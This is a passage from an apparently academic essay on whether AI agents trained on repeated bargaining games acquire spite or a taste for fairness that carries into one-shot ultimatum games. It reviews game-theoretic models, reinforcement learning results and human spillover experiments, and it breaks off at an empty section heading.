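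DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players know each other's preferences. To justify this, they cite results showing that players who learn from each other's behaviour over many rounds can, under certain conditions, form accurate beliefs about each other's preferences. An agent could therefore acquire a taste for refusing low offers in repeated training, where partners learn of it and improve their offers, and keep that taste in single anonymous games, where refusing only reduces its payoff.

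Training can produce a taste for fairness or spite only if the agent cannot switch the taste off. *Reciprocity* (Berninghaus, Korth and Napel, 2006) builds this restriction into its model. Pairs of players are randomly assigned the ultimatum game or the dictator game, and each player has the same social preferences in both and knows the other's. Players evolve a strong taste for reciprocity (returning kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness) but little concern for equality as such. A known wish to punish unkindness raises the offers a responder receives, and it does not lower a dictator's payoff, because the recipient has done nothing to punish. A concern for equality would make the dictator give money away. *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games* (Güth and Napel, 2006) also notes that aversion to inequality is an advantage in only one of the two games. An agent trained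 on both games might refuse unfair offers while giving others as little as it could.

### Rewards for beating the partner

Huck and Oechssler found an exception to the rule that a taste for refusing offers benefits a player only if others can see it. In their model, players cannot recognise each other's types. Each player meets everyone else in the group twice, once as proposer and once as responder. Suppose everyone offers 1 unit out of 10 and only one player is vengeful. In a group of N players, she refuses N − 1 offers and loses N − 1 units. Each of the others loses 9 units when she refuses their offer. She ends up with more than they do if N is below 10.

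Refusing an unfair offer lowers a responder's own payoff, but it lowers the others' payoffs more, and types multiply according to how well they do relative to others. Huck and Oechssler prove that in a population of any size, if it is divided into small enough groups, proposers almost always make the fair offer in the long run. These proposers have no taste for fairness and make the offer because they fear refusal.

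An AI developer can create the same pressure by rewarding agents for their rank. According to Macé and colleagues, if training selects whichever agent scores highest among those playing, lowering the others' scores helps an agent get selected. Suppose an agent's reward in the ultimatum game is its own payoff minus the proposer's. Accepting 2 out of 10 earns it 2 − 8 = −6 and refusing earns it 0, so it learns to refuse any offer below 5. Training with this reward reinforces refusal even in single anonymous games, whereas spite as a commitment device works only if others notice it.

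Caspar Oesterheld gives a starker example in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Players in a prisoner's dilemma tournament occasionally get the chance to deduct 100 points from an opponent's score, without being detected or losing any points themselves. A player who wants points has no reason to do this, but one who wants a high rank always does, and would even give up a few points for the chance.

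The incentive to hurt opponents is strongest in small tournaments. With two entrants, one player's loss is fully the other's gain, whereas in a large field a random opponent is unlikely to be a close rival. Oesterheld guesses that the incentive has been fairly weak in the simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments held so far, because they offer few ways to hurt an opponent without giving up much payoff. The ultimatum game does offer one, since a responder who refuses 1 unit out of 10 loses 1 while the proposer loses 9. But developers choose whether to rank agents, and an agent rewarded only for its own total payoff does not have this incentive.

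### Learning from records of people

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains an agent to imitate records of how people answered low offers. Repeated games supplied 80% of the records, and people refused 60% of the offers in them. The other 20% came from single games, where people refused 40%. Nothing in the records identifies the kind of game. A faithful imitator refuses

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

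of low offers in both kinds of game. If each offer is 2 units, it gives up an average of 1.12 units per single game, while the people it copied gave up 0.80.

Labels would let the imitator tell the games apart and bring its refusals in single games down to 40%, but not to zero, because the people in the records also refused when they played only once. With or without labels, the imitator doesn't need a taste for fairness or spite, since it only has to reproduce how often people refused. Macé and colleagues raise the further concern that training for imitation could favour a spiteful goal. If a person often retaliates without benefiting from it, an agent that acquires such a goal may match that person's record well.

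A system that tries to work out what people value can go wrong more directly. Economists often explain refusals with the model of inequity aversion that Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999, in which, as Berninghaus and colleagues describe it, people may sacrifice money to bring their payoff closer to someone else's. A player who has less than the other loses a fixed amount of utility, the envy weight, for each unit of the difference. A responder with envy weight α who accepts 2 units against 8 gets a utility of 2 − 6α. Refusing gives 0, so a refusal implies an α above 1/3. The same calculation for other offers gives:

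| Offer refused | Shortfall if accepted | Refusal implies an envy weight above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |

Someone who refuses 2 but accepts 3 therefore appears to have an envy weight between 1/3 and 3/4. But a responder with no envy would make the same choices if she thought there was a 10% chance of meeting the proposer again and expected that refusing would raise later offers to 5, as in the example of refusal under uncertainty above. A system that ignored this possibility would wrongly infer that she is envious.

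An agent that adopted the inferred taste would carry it into games where the person would behave differently. If she were certain that the game would not be repeated and that nobody would hear of her choice, she would accept the 2 units, but the agent would refuse them. The error also grows with the stakes. Because the model is linear, an agent with an envy weight of 1/2 refuses 20% of any sum, including 200,000 out of a million. The person was protecting her position in later deals over 10 units, and no improvement in those deals could be worth 200,000.

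Economists may have made the same mistake about people. *The Social Ultimatum Game* (Chang, Levinboim and Maheswaran) suggests that laboratory subjects bring habits from repeated dealings into the one-shot ultimatum game. If so, their refusals of offers need not reflect a taste for fairness.

Chang and colleagues also simulated a many-round game with several players, in which each player's minimum acceptable offer moved towards the offers it received. Six players began by expecting half of every sum. They kept this standard if they adapted slowly and rarely tried lower offers, but tended to lose it if they adapted faster and tried lower offers more often. Adding one player who started with very low offers could make the standard much less stable. An envy weight estimated for these players would differ between early and late rounds, even though the rules for their behaviour stayed the same.

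### Punishments that never happen in training

People sometimes take revenge far beyond what deterrence requires. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, which reports that people fit a punishment to the seriousness of the offence more than to the punishment's effect on future behaviour. It also reports that people in economic games take revenge on partners they know they will not meet again. If vengefulness evolved because it deters, it has generalised poorly, and an AI agent's learned tendency to punish might do the same.

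Macé and colleagues offer a toy example of how training could leave an excessively harsh punishment in place. In it, two agents train on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns each of them 4 per round and mutual defection 1. Both learn to defect for ever once their partner defects. The threat deters defection, so both cooperate in every round and neither retaliates. An agent that would forgive after one round of punishment would earn the same, so training does not favour the milder policy. After deployment, a partner defects once by accident, the agent defects for ever, and both earn 3 less in every later round.

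A tendency to refuse low offers could persist in the same way. If all proposers in training have learned to offer half, a responder that would refuse 2 out of 10 loses no payoff until someone makes it such an offer in a single game.

This argument has a gap. A punishment that never happens brings no reward either, so training might equally let it fade, just as players who would accept low offers can drift into a fair population in the model by Nowak and colleagues. Many reinforcement learning methods also make agents try random actions, some of which would provoke retaliation and reveal that it lowers the retaliator's payoff. The toy example is more plausible if the threat becomes effective early and exploration is rare, because training then has few chances to weaken the threat.

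Macé and colleagues add that a preference for punishment might be simpler to learn than how to calculate when punishment increases an agent's payoff. If so, that would be a reason to expect training to favour the preference. The unused threat alone does not provide such a reason.

### What spite costs and what it brings in

Turning down 2 units in a laboratory game is a small loss, but Macé and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that may one day have to choose between a settlement and a conflict that destroys much of what they are bargaining over. Suppose a settlement would give an agent 4 units and its rival 6, while a fight would leave each with 3 on average. A selfish agent would settle. An agent that subtracts s times its rival's payoff from its own values the settlement at 4 − 6s and the fight at 3 − 3s, so it fights if s exceeds 1/3. Spite makes the agent less averse to conflict,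 because the rival's losses offset part of its own. It also makes victory more attractive, because the loser ends up with less.

A rival who knows this may offer more. An equal split is worth 5 − 5s to the agent, which is better than fighting whenever s is below 1. Macé and colleagues accept that spite does not necessarily raise the expected losses from conflict, and that reducing spite could backfire. Competitors may offer worse deals to an agent they believe will not fight or refuse.

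Macé and colleagues expect this backfire effect to be fairly small, because other agents may not know enough about what shaped an agent's preferences to react to a change in them, or may have already committed to a bargaining position. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm. They also expect it to matter most if developers fail to give an AI the goals they intended, because humans then have less reason to mind if that AI gets a bad deal.

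Spite brings an agent better offers, and removing it brings worse ones, only if others can see the spite or at least know how common it is. An agent that acquired spite where partners could see it, and now deals with partners who cannot, gives up payoff when it refuses offers and gets nothing in return, so it would lose little if the spite were removed. Where partners do learn how an agent behaves, it can still refuse low offers to get better ones later without valuing anyone's loss.

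### Whether the agent has learned a value or a rule

Any of the four routes could lead an agent to refuse low offers, but the agent would not need a taste for fairness or spite to do so. It could follow a fixed rule, such as "refuse anything below 3 out of 10". That rule would deter low offers just as well, provided proposers knew about it. It could also earn a good rank in a tournament and match a set of human records. An agent following it would lose payoff in single anonymous games exactly as a spiteful agent would.

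Huck and Oechssler regard the difference between programmed behaviour and preferences as one of degree, because a sufficiently detailed rule could specify a response to every situation. *Egalitarianism and Evolution* (2026) draws a similar contrast between all-or-nothing dispositions to play one strategy and flexible behaviour guided by preferences. The difference matters in practice when a situation is unlike the training games. Suppose an agent trained only on ultimatum games receives 2 units from a dictator who keeps 8. The agent cannot refuse the 2 units, but it can pay 1 unit to destroy 3 of the dictator's. A rule about refusing offers does not cover this case. An agent with a spite weight above 1/3 pays, and so does one with an envy weight above 1/2.

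The argument for a learned value therefore needs a reason why training would favour a general taste over a collection of specific rules. DiGiovanni and colleagues provide one by penalising complexity. In a single game, a fixed action is simpler than working out the best reply to each opponent, so even a tiny penalty favours it. Across several games, an agent with fixed actions needs a separate one for each, while a single taste can guide its choices in all of them, so the taste is favoured if the penalty for each additional action is large enough.

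In simulations, populations of ten agents played two games in varying proportions. When the games were very similar, one fixed action served for both and no taste evolved. When one game involved strong harm to the other player and the second a weak benefit, the population became spiteful even if the harmful game was fairly rare. Once the harmful game made up about a tenth of play, making it more common hardly changed how spiteful the population became. An equal mixture of moderately harmful and moderately beneficial games produced mild altruism.

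In these simulations, the penalty for each additional action was at least a hundred times the penalty for working out best replies. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this may look unrealistically large. They reply that an agent has to develop a general method of choosing only once, but has to learn and recognise the right response in every new situation. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent to these penalties would be a tendency of training to find simpler solutions, and the simulations don't measure how strong that tendency is. The results do suggest that an agent trained on one bargaining game is more likely to learn a rule, while one trained on many different games is more likely to learn a taste.

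Evidence from language models does not yet settle whether they learn a taste for spite or a simple rule of hitting back. *neuralFOMO* (2025) describes a game in which the model Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to reduce its opponent's score, and interprets this as spite. But the model had cooperated until the opponent made an aggressive move, so a rule of hitting back would explain the choice equally well.

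*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) estimates how much weight language models' choices give to self-interest, aversion to inequality and a Kantian principle of acting as one would want both players to act. It offers the estimates as a simple summary of behaviour. The method can fit weights to an agent's choices whether the agent follows rules or has values. The weights would be better evidence of a value if they also predicted the agent's choices in games very different from those used to estimate them.

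A value should also persist to some extent when acting on it means giving up payoff. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they did when their choices cost or earned coins. Rewards disrupted the stated preferences of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model also often misjudged its spending or its balance, and sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left. A choice that looks like a deliberate sacrifice, or a refusal to make one, may therefore come from a mistake about money.

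## The case that capable agents adapt to the single game

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns an action to everything the agent might observe, which can include how many rounds remain and who will hear of the result. The same agent can therefore refuse 2 units out of 10 from a partner it will meet nine more times and accept 2 units from a stranger it will never meet again. An agent with a taste for fairness or a fixed minimum would refuse the same low offer in both cases. If capable agents learn to distinguish these cases, giving up payoff in single games is a sign of poor information or poor training, and it should become rarer as both improve.

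### What an agent needs to learn both games

To learn separate policies for single and repeated games, a reinforcement learner needs a cue in its observations that distinguishes the two, such as a round counter, the partner's name or a sentence in the instructions. Without a cue, it learns whichever policy has the highest average payoff across both kinds of game.

Training must also include single games, some with low offers, because an agent that never receives low offers can't learn to stop refusing them.

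For an agent to adapt to the single game, its reward has to favour different acts in one-shot and repeated games. The agent's own total payoff does this, but human approval may not if the judges like to see insulting offers refused. A reward that includes a term for equality may also fail to do so. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) gives learners in the ultimatum game one objective for payoff and another for fairness. The responder's strategy does not move steadily in one direction as the pressure for fairness increases, so a developer who adds a small reward for fairness may find it hard to predict which offers the agent will accept.

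Finally, the model must be able to represent the difference between one-shot and repeated games. A neural network that receives the cue as an input usually can, but a policy with one minimum acceptable offer for all games cannot, however long it trains.

Suppose all of these conditions hold for a responder who receives an offer of 2 out of 10. As in the earlier example, refusing once in a ten-round game raises the nine later offers to 5. The total payoffs are:

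| | Accept | Refuse once |
|---|---|---|
| **Ten rounds** | 20 | 45 |
| **One round** | 2 | 0 |

A simple learner keeps four payoff estimates, one for each act in each type of game. Whenever it tries an act, it moves that act's estimate for that type of game towards the payoff that followed, and it mostly chooses the act with the higher estimate. After enough trials of each act in each type of game, it refuses in ten-round games and accepts in single ones. If it cannot tell the games apart, it has only one estimate per act, and it refuses if the share of repeated games exceeds the earlier threshold of 2/27.

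If single games never occur in training, the estimates in the bottom row keep their starting values, so the agent's behavior in its first single game depends on whatever values the programmer chose.

A neural network uses shared parameters for repeated and single games, so training on repeated games also changes its behaviour in single ones, but the rewards don't determine how. For example, a very small model might estimate the advantage of refusing as a + b × label, where the label is 1 for a repeated game and 0 for a single one. Training on repeated games only fixes a + b at 25. A model with a = 25 and b = 0 fits the training data perfectly, as does one with a = −2 and b = 27, but the first refuses in single games too, while the second correctly accepts.

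The training method determines which pair of numbers the agent learns. Gradient descent, which changes parameters in small steps to reduce the error, would start both numbers at zero, raise them equally and stop at 12.5 each. The agent would then refuse in single games. If the programmer had coded single games as −1 instead of 0, the same training would give an estimate of 12.5 − 12.5 = 0, and the agent would be indifferent. The games and rewards are the same in both cases, so the difference in behaviour comes from an arbitrary choice of label.

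### Reasoning about a game the agent never played

Language models may not need practice in single games, because their training text includes game theory textbooks, worked examples of backward induction and many descriptions of the ultimatum game. A model that has learned this material can calculate the bottom row of the table. When told that the game is anonymous and will be played once, it compares 2 with 0 and accepts.

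Adapting to a single game requires the model to recognise the game, calculate the best act and then choose it. The first two steps should be easy for a capable model, since the rules fit into two sentences and the arithmetic is trivial. It is less certain that the model would act on the answer. A model that imitates people's refusals would still refuse, even if it could explain why refusing loses money. Further training on repeated negotiations could also reinforce refusal directly, so that the model refuses without calculating the payoff in a new situation.

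The argument is strongest for a model that has learned to pursue stated goals across a wide range of tasks. Training has rewarded such a model for working out how to achieve the goal it is given, such as earning as much as possible, and then doing it, even if none of the tasks was an ultimatum game. The argument is weaker when the model has not been given a goal. A capable model may also notice reasons to doubt that the game is really one-shot. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models respond to such cues and whether reasoning at length makes them do so.

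### Why refusals can survive training on single games

Two papers in a 1995 volume of *Games and Economic Behavior* show that even a learner that plays only single ultimatum games may never come to accept low offers, or may take an extremely long time to do so.

*Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) starts from experiments in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States in which subjects played the ultimatum game ten times in the same role, each time with a different partner. In the first round, the most common demand by proposers was half the sum in all four countries. By the tenth, it was 60% in Israel but still half in Slovenia and the United States. The experiments also included a market game in which several buyers, usually nine, bid for one seller's object. Standard theory predicts that one side gets nearly everything in both games, the proposer in the first and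 the seller in the second, but only in the market game did people quickly learn to play as predicted. By the tenth round of that game, between almost 40% and over 70% of bids were at the highest feasible prices, depending on the country.

Roth and Erev reproduced this contrast with a very simple learning rule. Each player has a number for each strategy, called its propensity. When a player uses strategy k and earns x, only that strategy's propensity changes:

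q_k(t + 1) = q_k(t) + x.

A player chooses each strategy with a probability equal to that strategy's propensity divided by the sum of the player's propensities. The rule gives a refusal no credit for better offers later, so it treats each round as a single game.

In the simulated ultimatum game, the proposer demands between 1 and 9 units out of 10, and the responder chooses the largest demand it will accept. Suppose each player's nine strategies start with equal propensities that add up to 10, so each strategy has an 11% probability of being chosen. If a proposer demands 5 and the responder accepts, the probability of demanding 5 rises to 41%. If a responder that accepts any demand faces a demand of 9, it earns 1, and the probability of its strategy rises only to 19%. A responder that would refuse any demand above 5 earns 5 when the proposer demands 5, which strongly reinforces a strategy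 that includes refusing low offers.

Proposers learn to avoid extreme demands faster than responders learn to accept them. Once extreme demands are rare, responders have even less reason to learn to accept them.

Roth and Erev tested several versions of the rule. In one, strategies whose probability falls below 1% disappear. In another, 5% of each payoff goes to neighbouring strategies, which keeps some experimentation going, and all propensities shrink by 0.1% per round, so that old experience gradually loses its weight. They ran 100 simulations of each with random starting propensities. The proposer's most likely demand after 100,000 rounds was:

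| Most likely demand | Rare strategies disappear | Experimentation and forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | 36 runs | 0 runs |
| 6 | 23 | 0 |
| 7 | 19 | 8 |
| 8 | 17 | 80 |
| 9 | 5 | 12 |

With experimentation and forgetting, the demand reached 9 in all five simulations that ran for a million rounds. In a small sample with twice as much experimentation, it was more often 8, even after a million rounds.

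The players' initial propensities had a large effect. In this version, when simulated players started with the propensities that people showed in their first two rounds and met changing partners, the average demand was still between 5.3 and 6.0 after 1,000 rounds. An AI agent trained for a long time on repeated games would also bring established habits to single games, and a learner of this kind would lose them slowly.

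Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, reach a similar result with a different model. It has a large population of proposers, who offer between 1 and 40 units out of 40, and a large population of responders, each with a minimum acceptable offer. A strategy's share of its population, x, grows in proportion to how far its payoff π exceeds the population's average payoff. A fraction d of the population learns from the wrong game and plays each strategy with a fixed probability θ. The share of a strategy therefore changes at the rate

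(1 − d) × x × (π − average payoff) + d × (θ − x).

The players in this model have separate responses for separate games, much as the adaptation view requires, but they sometimes confuse one game with another. The authors call these errors noise. In most of their calculations, confused players choose evenly among all strategies. Starting from an even spread of strategies, the most common offer in the long run depended on which population was noisier:

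| Noise among responders, compared with proposers | Final offer out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much | 9 |
| The same | 7 |
| One tenth | 2 or 3 |
| One hundredth | 1 |

Gale and colleagues expect responders to be the noisier population, because players are less attentive when little is at stake. A responder who refuses a very low offer loses almost nothing, while the proposer loses nearly the whole sum. When Gale and colleagues made noise depend on the stakes in this way, all 16 combinations of settings they tried from an even start led to an offer of 9.

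In a smaller version of the game, the proposer chooses between a high offer, which gives each player 2 units, and a low offer, which gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts. Let y be the share of responders who would accept the low offer. A low offer earns the proposer 3y on average, so the high offer is better as long as y is below 2/3. Responders who refuse low offers lose 1 unit each time they receive one, but if 99% of offers are high, this loss averages only 0.01 units per game.

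Noise pushes responders towards an even split between accepting and refusing low offers, which is enough to keep proposers generous. When noise is small overall, Gale and colleagues find that high offers can persist if responders are more than 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8, times as noisy as proposers. When responders are ten times as noisy, their equations give a stable state in which about 53% of responders would accept a low offer. A low offer then earns a proposer about 1.6, compared with 2 for a high one.

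The result depends on the payoffs and on how confused responders behave. If a successful low offer earned the proposer 5 instead of 3, it would be worth making even if half of responders refused, and the population would end up with low offers at any noise level. If most confused responders refused, however, high offers could survive again. The small game is only a rough guide to the full one, where equal noise is enough to sustain an offer of 7 out of 40. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* argues that the simplified analysis is more useful when tied to the full game, which contains a separate small game for each of these generous equilibria.

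Responders' initial habits could also last in the full game. When noise depended on the stakes and all responders began with the same minimum below 10, the final offer was generally that minimum. If proposers and responders both began at 10 or more, the final offer was nearly always 10. Gale and colleagues think people start an experiment with norms from everyday bargaining, where refusing can protect a reputation or leave time to look for a better deal.

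Responders almost never refuse an offer in these final states, because proposers have stopped making offers that responders would refuse. A developer who looked only at the refusal rate would think that responders had learned to accept such offers. Stopping training early could also mislead a developer. For nearly all noise levels, the most common offer first settled at about 9, even where it later fell to 1, and a developer who stopped once behaviour was no longer changing noticeably might save the agent at this stage.

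### Learners that look ahead

Recent studies of the ultimatum game often use Q-learning, a method that can reward an act for its later consequences. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, paired two Q-learners that alternated between proposing and responding. The sum was 1. In the main runs, proposers could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and responders chose a minimum from the same three values. Each player saw what both had chosen in the previous round. After choosing act a in situation s, earning π and arriving in situation s′, a player updated its estimate as follows:

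Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (π + γ × the highest estimate in s′).

The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count. Players also chose at random 1% of the time.

When players gave future payoffs a lot of weight (high γ) and updated slowly from new experience (low α), nearly all offers and minimum acceptable offers ended up at 0.5. Players that were shortsighted, or that quickly overwrote their experience, mostly settled on 0.3. The move toward fair play began when a responder that had been accepting 0.3 raised its minimum to 0.5 and went without a deal. In some runs the proposer then offered 0.5, and both players stayed there. In others it did not, and the responder went back to accepting 0.3.

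Zheng and colleagues conclude that players' learning is enough to explain fairness, without outside factors such as reputation. But in their two-player model, the same players meet every round and react to the previous round, so the game is repeated. Responders refuse because refusing can raise later offers. The shortsighted players, who are the closest to learners in a single game, mostly accept the low offer of 0.3 of the sum. This supports the adaptation view, although the offers people most often refuse are smaller than that.

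Other papers also link learned fairness to expected future gains. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) attributes the Q-learning results to players' memory of past rounds and to the prospect of future reward, which leads responders to hold out for more. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026) treats repetition itself as a way to achieve fairness, and notes that most models of repeated play are of the prisoner's dilemma.

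*Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (2023) reports that when players in models of the one-shot game copy successful strategies, they often end up making and accepting tiny offers. The same happened in the model by Nowak and colleagues when players had no information on past deals. Learning in single games can therefore lead players to stop refusing low offers. Whether it does depends on how often low offers occur, how strongly the learner reacts to small losses and how it behaves at the start.

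### Stronger learners and forced low offers

A defender of the adaptation view can reply that the 1995 learners were weak. Gale and colleagues say that their result does not apply to players who always switch to the best reply, because such players would all start accepting low offers as soon as accepting earned even slightly more than refusing. A learner that separately estimates the value of accepting and refusing each offer behaves almost like this. Once it has tried both responses to an offer of 2, it has seen that accepting earns 2 and refusing earns 0, which is enough for it to accept. The learners in Roth and Erev's model instead choose a single minimum acceptable offer, so success with generous offers can reinforce a plan to refuse low ones.

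Even a strong learner needs some low offers to learn from, and a developer can supply them by adding proposers that make low offers regardless of the response. In the small game, suppose 10% of proposers do this, all the others make high offers, and 1% of responders are confused. The equation for responders then settles where about 95% would accept a low offer. A low offer then earns the other proposers about 2.9 and a high one 2, so they begin to make low offers too.

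Making every agent act at random equally often may not be enough, because it makes proposers and responders equally noisy. In the full game, equal noise left the final offer at 7 out of 40, even when the noise was very small. The extra exploration has to come mainly from proposers.

The long waiting times matter less for AI agents than for people. Roth and Erev doubted that their models' long-run behaviour was relevant to economic life, noting that none of the annual labour markets they had studied had gone more than fifty years without substantial change. A computer can simulate a million rounds of a game with nine options using little computation, and Zheng and colleagues ran theirs for 100 million steps before taking measurements. Training a large language model on anywhere near that many negotiations would take far more computation, so for these models the choice of training games matters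 more than their number.

A developer also has to know that the problem exists. An agent that learns thousands of tasks at once may never correct a mistake that lowers its payoff by 2 units in one game out of a thousand. The average loss in training is only 0.002 units per game, and fixing almost anything else would raise the agent's score more. If the agent later works in a market where half of all deals are single games with low offers, the same mistake lowers its payoff by an average of 1 unit per game.

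## Experiments that train on repeated games and test on single ones

Researchers can test directly whether repeated play forms habits that carry over to single games by giving two groups different experience of repeated games, then comparing how they play the same single games. In such experiments on people, a short spell of cooperative repeated play has made subjects give away more money in single games but has not made them refuse more offers. Researchers have so far run only parts of this experiment with AI agents.

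### People after twenty minutes of repeated play

Peysakhovich and Rand ran their experiments at Harvard in 2012. Subjects first spent less than 20 minutes playing prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner for each game. In the cooperative environment, games had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. In the uncooperative one, the chance was 1/8 and the temptation to defect was higher. The cooperative group played 53 rounds over 10 games, and the uncooperative group played 51 rounds over 45 games. Subjects cooperated in about 71% of rounds in the first group and 15% in the second. Since cooperation earns more, Peysakhovich and Rand gave the uncooperative group a larger starting sum so that the cooperative group would not enter the next stage richer.

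The 96 subjects then played four anonymous one-shot games: the dictator game, the ultimatum game, a public goods game and a trust game. In the public goods game, four players choose how much to pay into a pot that grows by 60% before they share it equally. In the trust game, one player can send 50 units to another, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. Subjects stated their choice for every role and learned nothing about anyone else's choices.

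| Decision in the single game | After uncooperative play | After cooperative play |
|---|---|---|
| Given as dictator | 9.5% | 22.7% |
| Returned in the trust game | 22.1% | 33.7% |
| Paid into the pot | 26.2% | 39.5% |
| Subjects who sent money in the trust game | 46.2% | 54.6% |
| Offered in the ultimatum game | 35.0% | 38.3% |
| Minimum acceptable offer | 25.6% | 21.5% |

The differences in sending money and in the minimum acceptable offer are small enough to be due to chance. The dictator game gives the clearest evidence of lost payoff, because the recipient can do nothing in return. Dictators from the cooperative environment gave away 13.2 more units out of 100, worth 44 cents. In the ultimatum game, where even a selfish proposer has reason to make an offer, offers were only 3.3 units higher.

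Expectations might explain part of the pattern. Subjects from the uncooperative environment expected their partners in the trust game to return less, which gave them a selfish reason not to send anything. A dictator's payoff does not depend on her expectations of the recipient, but she may give more to people she believes are kind, and the recipients had gone through the same first stage as the dictators. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore reran the dictator game online with 237 people and told them that the recipient had not played the repeated games. Dictators gave 27.4% after cooperative play and 16.5% after uncooperative play.

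In the online version, every game had a continuation probability of 0.8. One group met partners who had chosen tit-for-tat, and the other met partners who had chosen always to defect. The difference in giving therefore came from how the partners behaved. If AI agents respond the same way, long repeated games against partners that never cooperate would make them less generous in single games.

Neither version had a group that went straight to the single games, so the results cannot show whether cooperative play raised giving above its usual level or uncooperative play lowered it. Peysakhovich and Rand predict that people in countries with strong institutions, such as the United States, would normally behave like the cooperative group. If they are right, most of the effect came from short games reducing the generosity that subjects brought from ordinary life. The experiment would still show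 that experience of one kind of game affects behaviour in another, but not that twenty minutes of repeated play teaches people to give up payoff.

The first stage affected reflective subjects much less, as the social heuristics hypothesis predicts. Peysakhovich and Rand identified these subjects using three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Among the 65 subjects who got at least one puzzle wrong, average giving across the five transfer decisions, estimated by regression, was about 25% after uncooperative play and 41% after cooperative play. Among the 31 who got all three right, the figures were about 36% and 33%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both figures fall between those of the other group, so the reflective subjects were not especially selfish.

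Other experiments have found weaker spillovers or none. Peysakhovich and Rand cite one by Bohnet and Huck, in which people behaved the same in a one-shot trust game whether they had previously played repeatedly with one partner or changed partners every time. In another, by Cooper and Stockman, the effects of earlier experience were small and faded quickly. Peysakhovich and Rand's own laboratory result also rests on few independent groups, because there were only six sessions and everyone in a session played in the same environment. Their online version is stronger here because participants played against strategies that others had chosen in advance, so they could not influence one another.

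### Giving carried over and refusing did not

Peysakhovich and Rand left the minimum acceptable offer out of their measure of prosociality because it did not vary with the other five decisions. Its correlation with giving as a dictator was 0.01. Their appendix reports that the minimum was 4.1 units out of 100 lower among subjects from the cooperative environment than among those from the uncooperative one, with a standard error of 3.7. Taken at face value, those figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 11 units to a rise of about 3. Cooperative repeated play made people more generous but did not noticeably raise the minimum offer they would accept.

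This counts against the simple prediction that agents trained on repeated games will both give too much and refuse too much. It is weaker evidence against a habit of refusing, because nobody in the first stage received an offer they could refuse. The closest thing to a refusal was defecting against a partner who had just defected. The experiment tested whether a habit of cooperating also leads to refusals, and apparently it does not.

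In a second experiment with 122 subjects, Peysakhovich and Rand replaced the giving games with games about punishment. In two of them, a bystander could spend up to 20 units to punish a player who had been selfish towards someone else, and each unit spent took 5 units from that player. For the most selfish act, the regression estimates imply that bystanders spent about 9.1 units after cooperative play and 7.1 after uncooperative play. Their punishment was also better targeted after cooperative play, since they spent about 0.5 units on punishing the most cooperative act, compared with 1.5 after uncooperative play. Nobody could repay the bystanders for punishing, so habits from the first stage had made some of them give up payoff to do it. Again, the effect appeared among intuitive subjects but not among reflective ones.

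In the remaining game in that experiment, subjects played the public goods game and could then pay to punish members of their own group. This is closer to refusing an unfair offer, because the punisher was one of the people who had lost out. Subjects from the two environments did not detectably differ in how much they punished members who had contributed less than they had. Together with the minimum acceptable offers, this means that cooperative play changed how people reacted to selfishness towards others, but not measurably how they reacted to selfishness towards themselves, which is what a refusal in the ultimatum game is a reaction to.

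After uncooperative play, a few subjects also paid to punish people who had contributed as much as they had or more, which hints at something closer to spite. Almost nobody did this after cooperative play. The evidence is weak, with p-values of 0.16 and 0.098 in the two tests.

A later experiment found no significant direct effect even on punishment by bystanders. *From Good Institutions to Generous Citizens* (Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand, 2017) replaced the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a repeated public goods game. According to the preprint, *From good institutions to good norms*, 516 participants played either with a central institution that punished or with no punishment. Those who played under the institution later gave more in a dictator game, but they were not significantly more willing to punish a selfish dictator on someone else's behalf. The only link was indirect, in that people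 who gave more also punished more.

Their surveys showed the same split between giving and punishment. Among 707 Americans, those with more confidence in the police and the courts gave more in the dictator game but did not punish more. The result for giving held up in a further sample of 1,705. These are weak correlations, so they add less evidence than the experiment does.

Stagnaro and colleagues explain the split by what the first stage rewarded. The institution made it profitable to contribute but not to punish, since it did the punishing itself. If people carry over only the behavior that was profitable, they should give more afterwards but punish no more than before. If they instead absorb a norm that everyone ought to cooperate, they should also punish those who break it. Peysakhovich and Rand interpreted their own results in this second way.

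The two results may be compatible. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma get some practice at punishing, because they enforce cooperation themselves by withholding it from partners who defect, while players under a central institution get no such practice. No experiment has tested this explanation, and it doesn't explain why players who had practised retaliation did not go on to demand better offers.

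To predict whether an AI agent will refuse low offers, we therefore need to know what its training games rewarded. An agent trained on repeated prisoner's dilemmas might give money away in single games and still accept an offer of 1 unit out of 10. An agent trained on repeated bargaining, where refusing a low offer brings better ones, has been rewarded for refusing, and the human experiments give no reason to think it would lose this habit in single games. The nearest evidence on bargaining is an experiment by Herz and Taubinsky, cited by Peysakhovich and Rand, in which people who had traded in highly competitive markets cared much less about fairness in the ultimatum game afterwards. Experience can therefore change how people play that game, but the experiment varied competition, not the chance of meeting again.

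### A language model trained on the prisoner's dilemma

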